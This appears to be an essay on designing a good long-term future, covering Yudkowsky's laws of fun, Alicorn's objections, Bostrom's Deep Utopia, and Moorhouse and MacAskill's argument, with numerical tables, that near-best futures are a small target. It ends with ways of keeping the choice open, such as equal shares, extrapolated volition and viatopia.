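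Another law is that people should care about things outside themselves. This is harder in a good world than in a bad one, because a real eutopia "will run low on victims to be rescued". Yudkowsky thinks its inhabitants could still care about friends, truth, freedom and common projects. He rejects the easy solution of having a dark lord invade to give everyone something to fight for.

Together these laws describe a good life rather than a feeling, which makes "fun" a misleading name. The philosopher Toby Ord asked Yudkowsky whether two people in identical brain states could be having different amounts of fun. Yudkowsky said they could, if one was in love with a real person and the other with a mindless puppet, because his theory was about what *should* be fun. Ord replied that "fun theory" was a strange name for this, since fun in the ordinary sense isn't what matters in it.

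### Whose laws?

The writer Alicorn objected in *Local Ordinances of Fun* that the laws would suit some people and make others miserable. She didn't want to make her own flute, or to "eat bugs for fifty years in a fake savannah" while she learned to fire pots for cooking. She expected to be almost unbearably bored before she ever had a flute to play, and said she would sing in the meantime. She didn't want to stop others from living that way, but she objected to enforcing it. She was also appalled by the law that improvements should come as a surprise, and asked whether somebody would stop her from planning a predictable future.

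Alicorn's deeper objection is that if the designer of a world forbids something because people would supposedly have more fun without it, anyone who wants that thing will know the designer is to blame for their disappointment. She doubted that she or anyone else could write laws good enough to impose on everyone forever.

Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong reader, replied that this is "emphatically NOT a suggested set of rules" for an AI to enforce. He thought the posts train readers to notice what is wrong with proposed utopias, and that one lesson from them is that nobody should try to write such rules by hand. In his view, a designer should instead give an AI a way to work out what the rules should be.

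Nesov is right about what the laws are for, since Yudkowsky presents them as advice to authors and futurists. But Alicorn's question also applies to the method for working out the rules, which has to give more weight to some people's wishes than to others'. Her worry has some basis in the laws themselves. In one, Yudkowsky warns that extra options can harm people even when they are free to refuse them, and in another he says that a dangerous option needs a lock that is difficult to open. Anyone who built a world on that advice would keep things from people who wanted them.

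The commenter Will Sawin suggested that the rules could differ from person to person, so that someone who only wants to play the flute would start with one and earn other rewards by playing it. This would meet many of her complaints without requiring agreement about what is fun. But someone would have to know each person very well and arrange that person's life to suit them, which is close to the choreography that the laws forbid.

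### When every problem is solved

The laws assume that people still have something to do. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what would be worth doing in a world where technology is as good as it can get and society is well run. He argues that much of our leisure would lose its purpose, as well as our jobs. Most people who worry about this think only of jobs, and suppose that we would spend the time on hobbies, exercise and our children. But a pill could keep you as fit as running does, a machine could choose presents your friends would like better, and a robot might be a more patient parent.

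Suits thought that only games would be left. Bostrom thinks quite a lot would remain, and describes it in five layers.

- **Pleasure.** People could feel far better than anyone does now, much as in Pearce's proposal to raise the whole range of feeling.
- **Rich experience.** The pleasure could come with an appreciation of beauty or truth instead of being blank.
- **Activity for its own sake.** People could do things as well as enjoy them.
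- **Artificial purpose.** They could set themselves goals, as players do in a game, and then need skill and effort to reach them.
- **Ties to other people and traditions.** Some things only you can do, because others want them from you.

The last layer is the strongest reply to Suits because it includes things that technology can't do on your behalf, just as a machine can't write your sister a letter from you. A friend may want you at her wedding, or you may have promised your grandfather that you would look after his orchard. Technology could, however, change people until they no longer wanted these things.

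Bostrom is less confident about keeping life interesting. People who can alter their brains could easily stop feeling bored, but he doubts that they could keep their lives interesting in a more objective sense. A small child discovers that solid objects and other people exist, and it is hard to think of anything an adult might learn in the next thousand years that would change her world as much. He also suggests that once the urgent problems are gone, people may notice subtler values, such as honouring the dead, that are easy to overlook while children are starving.

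He doesn't say how much pleasure these other things are worth, which the planner with the budget needs to know. His answer is more useful to people so rich that they hardly have to choose, since they can have enormous pleasure as well as weddings and orchards. But a planner who maximises total pleasure would still see every orchard as a waste of energy that could have produced more pleasure.

### How small is the target?

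Moorhouse and MacAskill try to work out how many possible futures come close to the best. They define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future is a eutopia if it has at least 90% of that value, and mostly great if it has at least 50%. They set the value of extinction at zero and use gambles to compare the value of other futures. For example, a eutopia is more than twice as good as another future if an even chance of eutopia or extinction is better than the other future for certain.

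They then describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond, wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. Most of us would be delighted with this future. But it might still lose much of its possible value if diversity matters and nearly everyone has chosen to live alike, or if society mistreats minds in ways its members don't notice.

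To show how one flaw could do so much damage, they suppose that the value of a future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The factors might be happiness, freedom and diversity. The table compares multiplying the factors with averaging them.

| Number of factors | Average value if we multiply | Futures above 0.5 if we multiply | Futures above 0.5 if we average |
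|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 15% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.13 | 3% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.08% | 50% |

With five factors, the share of futures that are mostly great rises to only about 0.6% if we measure against the best feasible future instead of a perfect score. Nearly all the pessimism comes from multiplying the factors. A future with four perfect factors and one at 0.1 is worth 0.1 if we multiply and 0.82 if we average. Multiplying seems right for consciousness, since nothing else in Yudkowsky's list would be worth much if nobody felt anything, but it seems wrong for diversity, because a world of happy, free and rather similar people is surely worth more than a tenth as much as a more varied one.

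The model also depends on the factors being independent, but a society wise enough to get one thing right will probably get others right too. In the extreme case, where all five factors always have the same score, 13% of futures score above 0.5 instead of 0.08%. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, but we can't tell where from the model.

Moorhouse and MacAskill make a separate argument based on scale. If value increases in proportion to the resources people use well, a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would have one 20-billionth of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. To do as well as possible, people would then need to find the arrangement of matter that gives the most value per unit and make as many copies of it as they could. It might be as large as a planet and have a long history, or it might be a moment of bliss in a computer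 no bigger than a sugar cube. As in the planner's problem, even someone who values many things would copy a single arrangement, although one the size of a planet could contain a lot of variety.

They call views like this "fussy", because so few futures satisfy them. They argue that most views on which value has a ceiling are fussy too, even though a happy solar system might seem enough to get close to that ceiling. Some of these views count good and bad things separately, each with its own ceiling. In a civilisation of billions of galaxies, even a tiny fraction of bad things can then add up to as much suffering as a whole star system could hold, which removes most of the value. If we add good and bad together first, the view is easier to satisfy but gives odd results. A million galaxies of misery balanced by a million of joy would be worth nothing, yet adding one happy star system could make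 the whole mostly great.

These are strong arguments against particular formulas, but they may count against using such formulas at all. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that, on their view, we should prefer a gamble with a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction to many truly wonderful futures, even if those were certain. They admit this isn't intuitive, and someone who finds it absurd could reasonably conclude that the measure is wrong.

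In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse pointed to a "missing mood" in how Better Futures measures value. A future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best possible one sounds barren, but it could still be far better than the present, and all its joy would be real. A reader called Rafael made a more practical criticism. He compared society to a ship drifting through better and worse waters, and thought it wiser to improve the ship than to aim for one small island that we will probably miss. He cited the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who argued in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* that the nearest improvement can lie in the opposite direction from the ideal.

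Moorhouse replied that asking whether an action makes a great future more likely is only a rule of thumb, and that he didn't want anyone to take a desperate gamble. He hoped that aiming for a great future and making gradual improvements would lead to similar actions in practice, such as preventing a few people from seizing power. If so, a planner can start with those actions and choose between the two aims later. Gaus's point matters more if the aims conflict, and nobody in the discussion had a rule for that case.

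### Leaving the choice open

A planner who doesn't know which target is right can divide the budget. Suppose she is unsure whether happiness simply adds up or has diminishing returns. The table shows how much of the best possible result each plan would achieve under each assumption.

| Plan | If happiness simply adds up | If returns diminish |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 units on bliss | 100% | 32% |
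| 100 units on bliss, 9 on each kind of varied life | 37% | 100% |
| 700 units on bliss, 3 on each kind of varied life | 79% | 78% |

The divided plan achieves nearly four fifths of what is possible on either view. This is an attractive compromise, but it assumes that we can compare a percentage on one view with a percentage on another. Moorhouse and MacAskill show that different methods of comparing them can change which option looks best, and they don't claim to know which method is correct.

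The planner could also give everyone an equal share and let them decide how to use it. Hedonists would buy bliss, Alicorn would buy somebody else's flute, and nobody would first have to settle what makes a life good. This respects people's wish not to have their lives planned for them. But people would choose mainly for themselves, so perhaps nobody would pay for things that benefit everyone. Somebody also has to decide who gets a share, which is difficult when people can create new minds, including minds built to feel constant bliss that they never chose.

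Another possibility is to have an AI work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Muehlhauser and Helm favour research on this, including Yudkowsky's 2004 version, "coherent extrapolated volition", which would follow humanity's wishes where they converge. If a man wants cake but wishes he didn't, the AI might help him stop wanting it instead of giving him more. Muehlhauser and Helm acknowledge that nobody knows whose values to start from, which method to use, or whether people's values would converge at all. If they don't converge, the planner still has to divide the budget.

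According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, which covers the series that includes *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill recommends aiming for "viatopia", a temporary state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, instead of any particular picture of the best one. A commenter on Alicorn's post had proposed something similar, a "Eutopia Interim Protocol", in which people might split into many small worlds to find out what is most fun, or change things slowly and only by majority vote.

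Keeping options open suits people who expect to learn more, but it has drawbacks. While society is still deciding, people go without whatever the best future would have given them, and someone has to stop any group from seizing the resources. Society also can't treat every choice alike, because some are harder to reverse. Someone who tries a varied life can give it up for bliss next year, but someone who has rewired herself for constant bliss will never feel any need to reconsider. Nozick's original machine brought its users out every two years to choose again, and society could offer bliss on the same terms.
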